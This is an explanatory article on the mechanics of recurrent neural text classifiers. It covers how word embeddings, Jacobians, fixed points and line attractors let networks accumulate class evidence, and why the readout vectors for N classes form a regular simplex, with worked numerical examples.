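# How Neural Text Classifiers Encode Class-Indicative Words

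## What are embeddings, hidden states and input Jacobians in a text classifier?

Text classification is the task of sorting texts into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter has two classes, a program that sorts news stories by topic may have four or forty, and a program that predicts a reviewer's star rating has five. Most such programs learn from thousands of texts that people have labeled with the correct class. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its predictions mostly match the labels.

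A class-indicative word occurs more often in texts of one class than in texts of the others, regardless of its meaning. For example, "football" is good evidence that a news story is about sports, and "awful" is good evidence that a review is negative. A neutral word, such as "the", occurs about equally often in all classes, so it provides little evidence of a text's class.

### The bag-of-words model

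The simplest classifiers of this kind ignore word order altogether. They reduce a text to a list of how often each word occurs in it, as if someone had cut the page up and shaken the words together in a bag. O'Connor (2024), in *Logistic Regression for Text Classification*, sets out the usual version: there is one weight for every pair of a word and a class, each class's score is the sum of the weights of the words in the text, and the class with the highest score wins. Suppose a model with two classes has learned these (invented) weights:

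| Word | Sports | Business |
|---|---|---|
| football | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| club | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| profits | −0.8 | 1.9 |

The text "football club profits" scores 2.0 + 1.0 − 0.8 = 2.2 for Sports and −0.5 + 0.2 + 1.9 = 1.6 for Business, so the model classifies it as Sports. A word that occurs twice counts twice. Most models also add a constant, called the bias, to each class's score, which can favour classes that are more common overall.

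A raw score of this kind is called a logit. Classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. For logits of 2.2 for Sports and 1.6 for Business, the powers are about 9.0 and 5.0, which gives probabilities of about 0.65 and 0.35. Logits of 12.2 and 11.6 would give the same probabilities because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a word that adds the same amount to every class's logit doesn't affect the probabilities.

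With two classes, one number per word, its weight, is enough. In sentiment classification, where the classes are "positive" and "negative", the weight measures the word's valence, meaning how positive or negative it is as evidence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) say in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* that "awesome" should get a high positive weight and "abysmal" a very negative one. Logistic regression, the standard way of finding the weights, picks the ones that make the correct labels of the training texts as probable as possible.

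A weakness of the bag-of-words model is that it must give "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" the same score, because they contain the same three words.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads a text one word at a time and carries a memory from each word to the next (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *RNNs and LSTMs*).

The network first looks the word up in a table that holds a vector, or list of numbers, for every word in the vocabulary. This vector is called the word's embedding, and x_t stands for the embedding of the t-th word in the text. The network learns these numbers during training, along with its other parameters. In the networks trained on real texts in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs* (Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues, 2020), the vocabulary had 32,768 entries and each embedding had 128 numbers, so the table held about four million numbers.

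The memory is a second vector, the hidden state, written h_t after the t-th word. The network computes it from the previous hidden state and the new embedding:

`h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)`

The function F is the same at every position in the text. In the simplest recurrent networks, F multiplies the previous hidden state by one learned matrix and the embedding by another, adds the two results, and passes each entry of the sum through a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps the entry between −1 and 1.

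A toy network whose hidden state is a single number shows how word order can affect the result. Its update rule is h_t = tanh(0.5 h_{t−1} + x_t), starting from zero, and the embeddings are +1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". The hidden state is 0.76 after "good" and −0.55 after "good bad", but +0.55 after "bad good". A bag-of-words model that adds the same two weights would give zero for both phrases. The later word counts for more in the toy network because the rule halves the old hidden state before adding the new word. A real trained network may or may not give later words more weight.

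Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long texts, and most practical ones add gates, which control how much of the old memory survives each step. The two best-known designs are the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU). In a GRU each entry of the new hidden state is a mixture:

`new value = g × old value + (1 − g) × candidate value`

The gate g lies between 0 and 1. At g = 0.98, the entry becomes 98 per cent of its old value plus 2 per cent of the candidate, which the network computes from the current word and its memory. The network recomputes g at every word, so an entry can stay almost the same at "the" and change sharply at "awful". The GRUs that Aitken and colleagues trained on real texts had hidden states of 256 numbers. Their LSTMs had 512 because an LSTM keeps a second memory vector.

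When the last word has gone in, the network has to name a class. It holds one more learned vector for each class, the readout vector r_i, of the same length as the hidden state. The logit of class i is the dot product of the readout vector with the final hidden state h_T, plus a bias:

`logit_i = r_i · h_T + b_i`

A dot product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. If the final hidden state is (0.8, −0.3), the Sports readout is (1, −1), the Business readout is (−1, 1) and the biases are zero, the logits are 1.1 and −1.1, and the softmax gives Sports a probability of 0.90. The logit is high when the hidden state points the same way as the readout vector. Jurafsky and Martin suggest thinking of each readout vector as a template for its class and the dot product as a measure of similarity. A classifier with two classes needs only one readout vector. *How recurrent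 networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) writes its single logit as wᵀh + b, where w is the readout vector.

A recurrent network can reproduce the bag-of-words model exactly. In such a network, each word's embedding is its row in the table of weights above, so "football" becomes (2.0, −0.5). F adds the embedding to the hidden state, and the readout vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The logits are then the same sums as before. Real recurrent networks have a far more flexible F, which can represent interactions between words that a sum cannot. We have to examine a trained network to find out how much of this flexibility it uses.

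### The two Jacobians

We can study F by measuring how the next hidden state would change if one of F's inputs changed slightly. For a function with one number as input and one as output, the derivative measures this. F takes in two vectors and returns a third, so it has a table of derivatives for each input vector. Each table is called a Jacobian matrix.

The input Jacobian, J_inp, covers changes in the embedding. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of the i-th number in the new hidden state with respect to the j-th number in the embedding:

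`J_inp[i, j] = ∂F(h, x)_i / ∂x_j`

For a GRU of the size just described, the input Jacobian, J_inp, has 256 rows and 128 columns. The recurrent Jacobian, J_rec, contains the derivatives with respect to the current hidden state, ∂F(h, x)_i / ∂h_j, and has 256 rows and 256 columns. Roughly, J_inp measures how strongly the network reacts to a new word, and J_rec measures how much of the network's existing memory carries over to the next step.

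Together they give a linear approximation of the network around some reference state s with no input:

`h_t ≈ F(s, 0) + J_rec (h_{t−1} − s) + J_inp x_t`

The first term is the state the network would move to from s if it received an embedding of all zeros. The second carries forward any difference between the actual hidden state and s. The third multiplies the new word's embedding x_t by the matrix J_inp to give the word's contribution. If s is an approximate fixed point (a state that would barely change without input) and the network is at s, then J_inp x_t is approximately the word's deflection, the change in hidden state that the word causes.

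The zero vector can serve as the reference even though no actual word need have an embedding of all zeros. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) also tried the average embedding of all words as the reference. This average lay within 0.008 of the zero vector, and the results did not change.

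Take a network with two numbers in its hidden state and two in each embedding, and suppose that at the current state the input Jacobian has the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.5, −0.3). Let the embedding of "football" be (2, 1). Then:

```
 0.6 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 =  1.4
−0.5 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = −1.3
```

The word shifts the hidden state by (1.4, −1.3). If the word is the last in the text, this shift raises the Sports logit by 2.7 and lowers the Business logit by 2.7, using the readout vectors from before, (1, −1) for Sports and (−1, 1) for Business.

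Suppose "the" has the embedding (1, −2), which is as long as (2, 1). The same multiplication gives (0.2, 0.1), and the Sports logit rises by only 0.1. The length of an embedding therefore does not alone determine how much a word matters. A word can be neutral because its embedding is close to zero, or because the embedding points in a direction that has little effect on the hidden state. A word can even change the hidden state substantially and still be neutral, provided the change is at right angles to the readout vectors and processing later words does not give it a component along them.

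A derivative describes very small changes, and replacing a vector of zeros with the embedding of "football" is a larger change, so J_inp x_t is only an estimate and has to be checked against the full network. The Jacobian also depends on the network's state. In a simple tanh network, each entry of J_inp is a learned weight multiplied by 1 − h², where h is the new value of the corresponding hidden-state entry. A weight of 0.8 gives a sensitivity of 0.8 when h is 0 but only about 0.15 when h is 0.9, because tanh is nearly flat there. The same word can therefore have different effects depending on the words before it. In the additive network that copies the bag-of-words model, a word's effect does not vary in this way because the input Jacobian is the same at every state.

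Hidden states with 256 entries have too many dimensions to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If two or three of these directions account for nearly all the variation, plotting the points along them loses little information.

### Datasets, and a puzzle

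Four collections of labelled text come up again and again in this research. Siino, Tinnirello and La Cascia (2024), in *The Text Classification Pipeline*, give their sizes:

- **AG News** has 127,600 short news items in four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology.
- **Yelp** has 700,000 reviews of businesses in its five-star version, and there is a second version with only positive and negative labels.
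- **IMDB** has 50,000 film reviews, half of them positive and half negative.
- **Stanford Sentiment Treebank** has 11,855 single sentences from film reviews, graded in five steps or, in a smaller version, two.

Length is one of the larger differences between the datasets. Aitken and colleagues report an average of 143 words for a Yelp review and 35 for an AG News description, while a Treebank sentence has around 19.

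Maheswaranathan and colleagues plotted the hidden state of an LSTM trained to classify reviews, with one curve for each unit (a single entry of the hidden state) over the first 150 tokens of a positive and a negative text. They describe the individual units, whose curves are tangled together, as "inscrutable" at a glance. Other researchers had found a few units with an interpretable function. But Maheswaranathan and colleagues cite evidence that such units matter no more to a network's performance than the rest, so studying only those units could mislead.

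Simply adding up evidence from individual words also classifies text quite well. Bag-of-words models come within a few points of neural networks, including much newer ones, on many topic and review datasets. *A thorough benchmark of automatic text classification* (Cunha, Rocha and Gonçalves, 2025) found linear models on word counts about four points behind the best fine-tuned large language models on AG News, but about seventeen behind on the two-class Treebank. In *Baszta* (2026), which concerns a safety classifier for Polish text, a logistic regression on counts of words, word pairs and character fragments scored about four points below a fine-tuned transformer on texts like the training data.

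The networks may do something much more complex than adding up words and get only a modest gain from it. Or they may mostly add up words, but in a form spread over hundreds of units, so it isn't visible in any single unit.

In three studies, overlapping groups of researchers, most of them at Google, tried to decide between these by analyzing trained recurrent networks with the tools above. In 2019, Maheswaranathan and colleagues started with two-class tasks, training four kinds of recurrent network on Yelp, IMDB and the Treebank. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then studied phrases such as "not bad", in which one word changes the effect of another. Aitken and colleagues moved on to tasks with more than two classes, including news topics, star ratings, and emotions that can occur together in one text. Transformers, which have no step-by-step hidden state, have since replaced recurrent networks.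 The twelve classifiers in Cunha and colleagues' benchmark include at least seven transformers and no recurrent networks. Recurrent networks are still convenient to analyze because everything they retain from the text so far is in the hidden state, so researchers can observe how each word changes it.

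## How does a single word move the hidden state, and how long does the effect last?

The trained networks roughly add up words. Multiplying a word's embedding by the input Jacobian gives the change that the word makes to the hidden state. Most of this change fades within a few words, but the part along one slow direction often lasts longer than a whole review. Words such as "delicious" and "mediocre" cause large changes along that direction, and neutral words cause almost none. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found this in networks trained on reviews, and Aitken and colleagues found a similar mechanism in networks that sort news stories by topic.

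### Approximate fixed points

To isolate the effect of one word, we need a hidden state that would stay nearly constant without it, such as an approximate fixed point h*, where h* ≈ F(h*, 0).

Maheswaranathan and colleagues searched for these points numerically. They measured how far a state h moves in one step without input:

`q = (1/N) ‖h − F(h, 0)‖²`

Here N is the number of entries in the hidden state, and the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Starting from states that the network had visited while processing reviews, an optimization program adjusted h to make q as small as possible. A state counted as a fixed point if q was below 0.00000001. With 256 entries, such a state moves less than 0.0016 per step. The search yielded about 500 fixed points for each type of network.

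They also checked that the network's hidden state is usually near these points. They started the network from randomly chosen states it had reached while reading test reviews and ran it without input. The state's movement, relative to the length of the state vector, was often small from the start and dropped to nearly zero within a few steps.

The points may not be exactly fixed. Aitken and colleagues say their experiments can't distinguish exact fixed points from states that drift very slowly. In a network trained on news stories, the drift was so slow that the state would move a distance of less than 0.1 over a story of average length. Drift this slow makes practically no difference to a classifier that only has to remember evidence until the end of the text.

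### The effect of one word, step by step

Near a fixed point, the linear approximation of the network becomes simpler. Write Δh for the difference between the hidden state and h*. Then:

`Δh_t ≈ J_rec Δh_{t−1} + J_inp x_t`

Suppose the network is at h* when it reads a word with embedding x. The word moves the state by J_inp x. Every later step multiplies this difference by J_rec, so if k more words follow, what remains of the word's effect is:

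`(J_rec)^k J_inp x`

In the approximation, later words add their own pushes without changing earlier ones. The final state is h* plus the sum of what remains of each word's push, which makes this a bag-of-words model where a word's weight can also depend on its distance from the end of the text.

Most matrices turn a vector as well as stretching it, but for each matrix there are special directions, the eigenvectors, that it only stretches or shrinks. If r is an eigenvector of J_rec, then J_rec r = λr, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. After k steps, a push along r has been multiplied by λ^k. (Some eigenvalues are complex numbers. They come in pairs, and a push in such a pair rotates as it grows or fades, at a rate set by the magnitude |λ|.) We can usually write any push as a sum of pushes along the eigenvectors of J_rec, which gives:

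`(J_rec)^k J_inp x = Σ_a λ_a^k r_a (ℓ_a · J_inp x)`

Each term in the sum is an eigenmode. The left eigenvector ℓ_a determines how much of the word's change to the hidden state goes into mode a. The right eigenvector r_a gives the direction of that part of the change, and the eigenvalue λ_a determines how fast it fades.

We can continue the earlier example, in which "football" shifted a two-number hidden state by (1.4, −1.3). Let the recurrent Jacobian have the rows (1, −0.4) and (0, 0.2). Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.2, with these eigenvectors:

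```
λ_1 = 1      r_1 = (1, 0)    ℓ_1 = (1, −0.5)
λ_2 = 0.2    r_2 = (1, 2)    ℓ_2 = (0, 0.5)
```

The dot product of ℓ_1 with (1.4, −1.3) is 2.05, and the dot product of ℓ_2 with it is −0.65. So k words after "football", its effect on the hidden state is:

`2.05 × (1, 0) − 0.65 × 0.2^k × (1, 2)`

For k = 0 this is the original push, (1.4, −1.3). One word later it is (1.92, −0.26), and after several words it settles at (2.05, 0). With the Sports readout (1, −1), the contribution of "football" to the Sports logit starts at 2.7 and settles at 2.05. The contribution of "the", whose push was (0.2, 0.1), starts at 0.1 and settles at 0.15.

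The example also shows why we need two kinds of eigenvector. The network holds its lasting memory along r_1, the direction (1, 0), but a push of (0, −1), at right angles to r_1, still leaves a lasting effect of 0.5 because its dot product with ℓ_1 is 0.5. The size of a word's lasting effect therefore depends on the dot product of its push with ℓ_1, while r_1 gives only the direction of that effect in the hidden state.

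If one eigenvalue is close to 1 and the others are much smaller, only one term survives after a few words, and λ_1^k stays close to 1:

`lasting effect ≈ r_1 (ℓ_1 · J_inp x)`

Maheswaranathan and colleagues call ℓ_1 · J_inp x the input projection. In a two-class network with readout vector w, the word's lasting contribution to the logit is the input projection multiplied by w · r_1. This contribution is a single number for each word, like its weight in a bag-of-words model.

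In practice λ_1 isn't exactly 1, so even this effect fades. The time constant τ expresses the rate of fading in words (strictly, in tokens, the units into which the program splits the text). Setting |λ|^k equal to e^(−k/τ) gives:

`τ = 1 / |log |λ||`

The logarithm is the natural one. After τ words, about 37 per cent of the push remains. A small change in an eigenvalue near 1 makes a great difference:

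| Magnitude of eigenvalue | Time constant (words) | Left after 10 words | Left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 1,000 | 99% | 84% |
| 0.99 | about 100 | 90% | 17% |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 11% | practically nothing |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.1% | practically nothing |

### The line attractor in review classifiers

Maheswaranathan and colleagues' main example is an LSTM that classifies Yelp reviews as positive or negative. When they applied PCA to its hidden states on 1,000 test reviews, two or three components accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation. An untrained LSTM's hidden states on the same reviews spread over many more dimensions, so the low-dimensional structure came from training.

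The fixed points lay along a slightly curved line that ran in the direction of the readout vector. A state beside the line quickly moves back to it, and a state on the line stays about where it is. This arrangement is a line attractor, the one-dimensional case of an attractor manifold. The state's position along the line works as a running total of sentiment. The state starts each review near the middle, positive words move it toward one end and negative words toward the other, and it barely moves during a stretch of neutral words.

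The time constants fit this description. The slowest mode's was about 1,000 tokens, the next two modes' were about 100, and the rest were shorter. The average review in this version of the dataset had about 175 words. By the table above, the slowest mode would retain about 84 per cent of the first word's effect at the end of an average review, and the next two would retain about 17 per cent. Those two modes can still retain much of the effect of the last fifty words, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues expected several modes to contribute to the network's performance, but they limited their analysis of individual words to the slowest one.

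To get words of known valence for that analysis, they trained a separate bag-of-words classifier and used its weights to pick 100 positive, 100 negative and 100 neutral words. They then computed the push J_inp x for each word at each fixed point. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions, and neutral words pushed it much less. The average input projections were also near zero for neutral words, and large with opposite signs for positive and negative words.

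This held at fixed points all along the line, so a negative word moves the state in the same direction whether the review has been favourable or unfavourable so far. The right eigenvector r_1 also pointed along the line far more closely than random vectors did, so the part of a word's effect that the network retains shifts the state toward a neighbouring fixed point. Since the line runs along the readout vector, this shift changes the logit.

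Maheswaranathan and Sussillo followed the effect of single words over time in a GRU trained on Yelp. When the network read "awesome", "good", "bad" or "awful", the logit jumped, then part of the change faded over about 50 tokens and the logit settled at a steady value. The toy example above shows the same pattern, with its drop from 2.7 to 2.05. Two modes, with time constants of about 7 and 20 tokens, produced most of the temporary part, and removing them from the hidden state made it shrink or disappear. A word's effect on this network therefore has a temporary part that lasts for tens of words and another part that lasts to the end of the review. A word near the end affects the prediction more because the temporary part of its effect has not yet faded.

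The memory of some networks may involve more than one slow mode. In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) trained a GRU on IMDB film reviews, recorded its hidden states on 64 test reviews, and fitted a single matrix to predict each hidden state from the one before. Four of the matrix's eigenvalues had magnitudes above 0.99. The formula above gives them time constants of about 10,000, 285, 172 and 172 tokens. Naiman and Azencot found that two of the four modes tracked positive words and the other two tracked negative words, and concluded that the attractor has more than one dimension.

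Their matrix receives no words, however, so it has to capture the average effect of the words in the reviews along with the network's memory, while J_rec describes only the memory. The four modes are a reason to doubt that sentiment networks keep exactly one number, but they don't contradict the measurements on Yelp, where the second and third modes were also fairly slow.

### "Football" in a news story

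Aitken and colleagues measured the effect of words more directly. They ran the full network on texts and recorded each word's deflection, the change in hidden state h_t − h_{t−1}, which requires no linear approximation. The deflection includes any drift that would have happened without the word, but this drift is tiny near a fixed point.

Aitken and colleagues trained a GRU on a version of AG News with only three classes, which they list in a talk as World, Sports and Business. Its hidden states lay close to a plane. The word "football" moved the hidden state far toward the Sports part of the plane, while most words moved it little within the plane. For LSTMs trained on the three-class and four-class versions, the example words were "sox" (as in the baseball teams), "bankruptcy", "military" and "computer". A given word caused roughly the same shift everywhere in the plane, which suggests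 that word order has little influence.

Real news articles have no independent record of how much evidence each word should carry, so Aitken and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial language. It has one evidence word for each class and one word, "neutral", that carries no evidence for any class. The correct class is the one with the most evidence words. In a trained network with three classes, each evidence word pushed the hidden state along the readout vector of its own class, and the average push from "neutral" was almost zero.

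In the three-class news network, two modes had time constants comparable to the length of a story, and nearly all the others faded within a few words. The network has two slow modes because tracking how three classes compare takes two numbers.

A small calculation shows how pushes in a plane become scores. Suppose the three readout vectors have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart:

```
Sports     (0, 1)
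Business   (0.87, −0.5)
World      (−0.87, −0.5)
```

The next table gives four words with invented deflections. Each logit change is the dot product of the deflection with the readout vector.

| Word | Deflection | Sports | Business | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0.02, −0.01) | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.01 |
| football | (0.1, 1.5) | +1.50 | −0.66 | −0.84 |
| club | (0.1, 0.4) | +0.40 | −0.11 | −0.29 |
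| profits | (1.2, −0.6) | −0.60 | +1.34 | −0.74 |

If the hidden state starts at (0, 0) and does not decay, the text "the football club profits" moves it to (1.42, 1.29). The logits are then 1.29 for Sports, 0.59 for Business and −1.88 for World, which the softmax converts to probabilities of about 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03.

Apart from rounding, the changes in each row add up to zero because the three readout vectors do. A word that moves the hidden state within this plane therefore can't raise all three logits at once. For example, "football" is evidence for Sports and against the other two classes.

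The network gradually forgets a word when the eigenvalues of its slow modes are below 1. If both slow modes have an eigenvalue of 0.99 and thirty more words follow "football", the network retains 0.99^30, or about 74 per cent, of the push, and the word's contribution to the Sports logit falls from 1.50 to 1.11. In a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.5, less than a billionth of the push would remain after thirty words.

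### The embedding and the Jacobian only matter together

Aitken and colleagues attribute the deflections to how the network arranges its embeddings and its input Jacobian together. A little algebra shows why neither is enough alone. We therefore can't identify the class-indicative words just by checking which embeddings are long or which point the same way.

A recurrent network of the types described here uses the embedding x only after multiplying it by learned matrices. Take any matrix A that has an inverse. Replace every embedding x by Ax, and replace each learned matrix W that multiplies embeddings by WA⁻¹. The network then computes the same products as before, because WA⁻¹Ax = Wx, so all of its hidden states and predictions are unchanged. Its input Jacobian has become J_inp A⁻¹, and the push from a word is:

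`(J_inp A⁻¹)(A x) = J_inp x`

Take the two words from the earlier example, "football" with embedding (2, 1) and "the" with embedding (1, −2), and an input Jacobian with the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.5, −0.3). Let A multiply the first number of each embedding by 5 and halve the second. The new embeddings are (10, 0.5) and (5, −1), and the new Jacobian has the rows (0.12, 0.4) and (−0.1, −0.6). For "football":

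```
 0.12 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.5 =  1.4
−0.1  × 10 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −1.3
```

"Football" still gives a push of (1.4, −1.3) and "the" still gives (0.2, 0.1), but their embeddings look completely different from before. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a common measure of their similarity, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For "football" and "the", it has risen from 0 to 0.97. Someone who compared only the new embeddings would wrongly conclude that the network treats the two words almost alike.

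A penalty on the size of the learned numbers removes much of this freedom. Aitken and colleagues trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the squares of the network's parameters. Suppose the squares of the embeddings add up to 4 and so do the squares of the matrices that multiply them, for a total of 8. If we double the embeddings and halve the matrices, the sums become 16 and 1, a total of 17. The predictions are the same but the penalty is higher, so training favours the first version. At the lowest penalty, A can only be a rotation or a reflection, which doesn't change lengths or angles. The angles between embeddings are then definite, but they depend partly on the penalty, so a different penalty could give different angles for the same predictions.

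In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved a similar result for simpler, linear models. In some of these models the cosines between learned embeddings aren't unique, and in others the form of the penalty controls them. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) concludes that researchers should rely on quantities that stay the same under an invertible change of coordinates. J_inp x and the input projection both stay the same when the coordinates of the embeddings change.

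### How the researchers chose the words

Maheswaranathan and colleagues chose the 300 words in the Yelp analysis using the weights of a bag-of-words classifier. Those weights are independent of the LSTM, although both models learned from the same kind of data. If they had chosen the words that moved the LSTM's hidden state the most, the large effects of those words would have been no surprise.

But the positive and negative words are the extreme cases. We learn little about "adequate" or "loud" from seeing the network push "amazing" and "horrible" in opposite directions. The results for the three groups also don't show how closely a word's input projection follows its bag-of-words weight across the whole vocabulary. In the later study, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used a vocabulary of 90,000 words and measured the effects of preceding words on 200 of them, again the most positive and the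 most negative by bag-of-words weight. They say the results don't depend on the particular set they chose.

The claim that most words barely move the state in the news classifier is based on plots of deflections. Aitken and colleagues don't report the distribution of deflection sizes over the whole vocabulary, though it would be easy to compute, since one matrix multiplication gives J_inp x for every entry. It is also unclear whether "most words" means most entries in the vocabulary or most of the words on a page. These counts differ because a few very common words make up a large share of any text. I expect the claim to hold under either count, but how strongly it holds is unknown.

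### Errors of the linear approximation

To test the linear approximation, Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed each next state twice while the LSTM read test reviews, once with the full network and once with the linear formula at the nearest fixed point. The two results differed by about 10 per cent of the length of the full network's state vector.

This error is measured relative to the whole state, not to the change caused by one word. If the state has length 5, a 10 per cent error is 0.5, which could be larger than the change caused by an ordinary word. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo made a more relevant comparison in a GRU trained on a small artificial language, where the linear estimate of a word's effect on the output averaged about 92 per cent of the true effect.

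The linear version's errors accumulate over a whole review. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran it for many steps, its path drifted away from the real network's, and it classified reviews much less accurately. This is partly because the slow mode preserves errors as well as it preserves evidence. With an eigenvalue of 0.999, an error of 0.01 per word, always in the same direction, grows to about 1.6 over 175 words. A linear model that they trained directly on the reviews did only about 3 per cent worse than the LSTM, so linearity itself does not explain the drop in accuracy. The formula (J_rec)^k J_inp x is therefore a good guide to what kind of effect a word has, but it cannot replace the network.

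Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, describe two further difficulties. The search for fixed points produces a collection of points but no rule for which one to use at a given state, so researchers usually take the nearest. Also, the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which normally justifies linearization, doesn't apply if an eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, as in a perfect line attractor. Smith and colleagues say this has not caused major trouble in practice.

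Their remedy is to train the recurrent network together with a linear model that approximates it and a small extra network that picks the point around which to make the approximation. On an artificial memory task, the linear model's error over entire runs was much lower than the standard method's error over single steps. They tested the approach on artificial tasks and on recordings from a monkey's brain, but not on text.

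The matrix that Naiman and Azencot fitted to their IMDB network predicted each state from the network's true previous state, so its errors could not accumulate. This limits its value as a counterexample, even though its predictions led to the same classification as the network's own states in over 99 per cent of cases. Their error measure, 0.095, is a ratio of squared lengths, so its square root, about 0.31, is the figure to compare with the 10 per cent for the Yelp LSTM.

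### Networks that work differently

Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a line attractor in nearly all of their networks. The exception was a simple recurrent network, without gates, trained on Yelp, whose hidden state showed an unstable oscillation. It classified 92.96 per cent of test reviews correctly, compared with 93.37 per cent for the bag-of-words model and 95.05 per cent for the LSTM.

Training can also remove the long memory. When Aitken and colleagues penalized parameter size very heavily, their review classifiers had no modes left that could hold information for the length of a review. These networks still did better than chance, and Aitken and colleagues could not explain how.

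A more recent exception concerns short texts. In *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) trained small recurrent networks to sort voice-assistant requests into seven classes, such as playing music or asking about the weather. They searched for fixed points from more than 25,000 starting hidden states and found only a handful of distinct ones. A GRU with a 16-entry hidden state had three stable points, to which nearby states return, and four saddle points, which attract the state along some directions and repel it along others.

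In such a network, whether a word has a lasting effect depends on where the state is when the word arrives. The effect fades once the input stops if the state is still in the region that leads back to the same stable point, but it becomes permanent if the word pushes the state across the boundary into another region. Text length may explain the difference from the review classifiers. The sample requests in Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues' paper are five to seven words long, so there is little need for a running total over hundreds of words.

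## How do the classes determine the directions in which words push?

A network that sorts texts into N classes usually needs only N − 1 numbers to track the evidence, because the softmax output doesn't change when a word adds the same amount to every class's score. The two-class review networks therefore store evidence along a line, and the three-class news network stores it in a plane. Relations between the classes can lower the number further. Star ratings from one to five need only about two dimensions because they form a scale. Labels that can occur together in one text need about one dimension each.

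### Why N classes need N − 1 dimensions

Suppose a collection of news stories has equal amounts of text in three classes, and four words occur in them this often (the numbers are invented):

| Word | Sports | Business | World | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| football | 90 | 15 | 15 | 40 |
| profits | 3 | 78 | 9 | 30 |
| minister | 6 | 18 | 66 | 30 |
| the | 1,000 | 1,010 | 990 | 1,000 |

The three counts for a word form its evidence vector. Imagine a bag-of-words model that uses these counts, scaled down, as its weights. Subtracting a word's mean from all three of its weights lowers every logit by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The table becomes:

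| Word | Sports | Business | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| football | +50 | −25 | −25 |
| profits | −27 | +48 | −21 |
| minister | −24 | −12 | +36 |
| the | 0 | +10 | −10 |

The most frequent word, "the", now has the smallest numbers. Each row adds up to zero, so the third entry is always minus the sum of the first two. Two numbers per word are therefore enough, or N − 1 with N classes.

The original evidence vectors are points in three-dimensional space. Subtracting the mean removes their component along the direction (1, 1, 1) and leaves points in the plane perpendicular to it.

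Aitken and colleagues found that the hidden states of a three-class network form a flat triangle, not the cube they had expected. They explain this with the argument above. In their account, a network could give each class its own direction, at right angles to the others, and move one step along it for each piece of evidence for that class. Because the softmax makes the total amount of evidence irrelevant, a plane is enough to represent what remains.

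The extra dimension is possible with a softmax, but it has no effect on the predictions. Removing it lowers the penalty on the squares of the network's parameters. For example, the squares of the entries in the readout vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) add up to 3. Subtracting the vectors' average, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), from each of them changes every logit by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same, but the squares then add up to only 2.

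### The angle between readout vectors

The same subtraction gives the angles. Start with N readout vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and subtract their average. Each new vector has 1 − 1/N in its own position and −1/N in the others. The dot products are:

```
r_i · r_i = (1 − 1/N)² + (N − 1)/N² = (N − 1)/N
r_i · r_j = −2(1 − 1/N)/N + (N − 2)/N² = −1/N
```

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so:

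`angle = arccos(−1/(N − 1))`

| Classes | Angle | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | line segment |
| 3 | 120° | equilateral triangle |
| 4 | 109.5° | regular tetrahedron |
| 10 | 96.4° | nine-dimensional simplex |

The vectors point from the center of a regular simplex to its corners. This shape is a line segment for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a regular tetrahedron for four. No arrangement can place every pair of classes further apart. The squared length of the sum of N vectors of length 1 is N + N(N − 1) times the average cosine between pairs. Since a squared length can't be negative, the average cosine can't be lower than −1/(N − 1), which is its value for the simplex.

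This arrangement also occurs in other kinds of networks and data. Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered in 2020 that when a deep classifier is trained until its error on the training data approaches zero, the final-layer vectors of each class shrink to a point and the points form a regular simplex. They named this neural collapse. Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* that the simplex requires the number of classes to be at most one more than the number of dimensions, and that other shapes appear beyond that. A GRU with 256 hidden-state entries can fit a simplex with 257 corners, so the text classifiers here have enough dimensions.

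### Triangles and tetrahedra in trained networks

The artificial language of Aitken and colleagues provides a clean test, with one evidence word per class and one neutral word. They generated phrases of a fixed length and assigned ties to the lowest-numbered class. The results changed little when they made all possible combinations of evidence counts equally common, chose each word at random, or varied the phrase length.

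With three classes, two principal components contained more than 97 per cent of the variance of the hidden states. Aitken and colleagues then trained ten networks, each from different random starting values, on every version with 2 to 10 classes. With N classes, N − 1 components always contained more than 95 per cent of the variance. The readout vectors had nearly equal lengths, and the angles between them almost exactly matched the formula.

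The result for the angles is the stronger evidence. Aitken and colleagues tried five ways of measuring dimension and kept two of them because those agreed best with the theory. One was the number of principal components needed to reach 95 per cent of the variance. The other was the participation ratio:

`participation ratio = (μ_1 + μ_2 + …)² / (μ_1² + μ_2² + …)`

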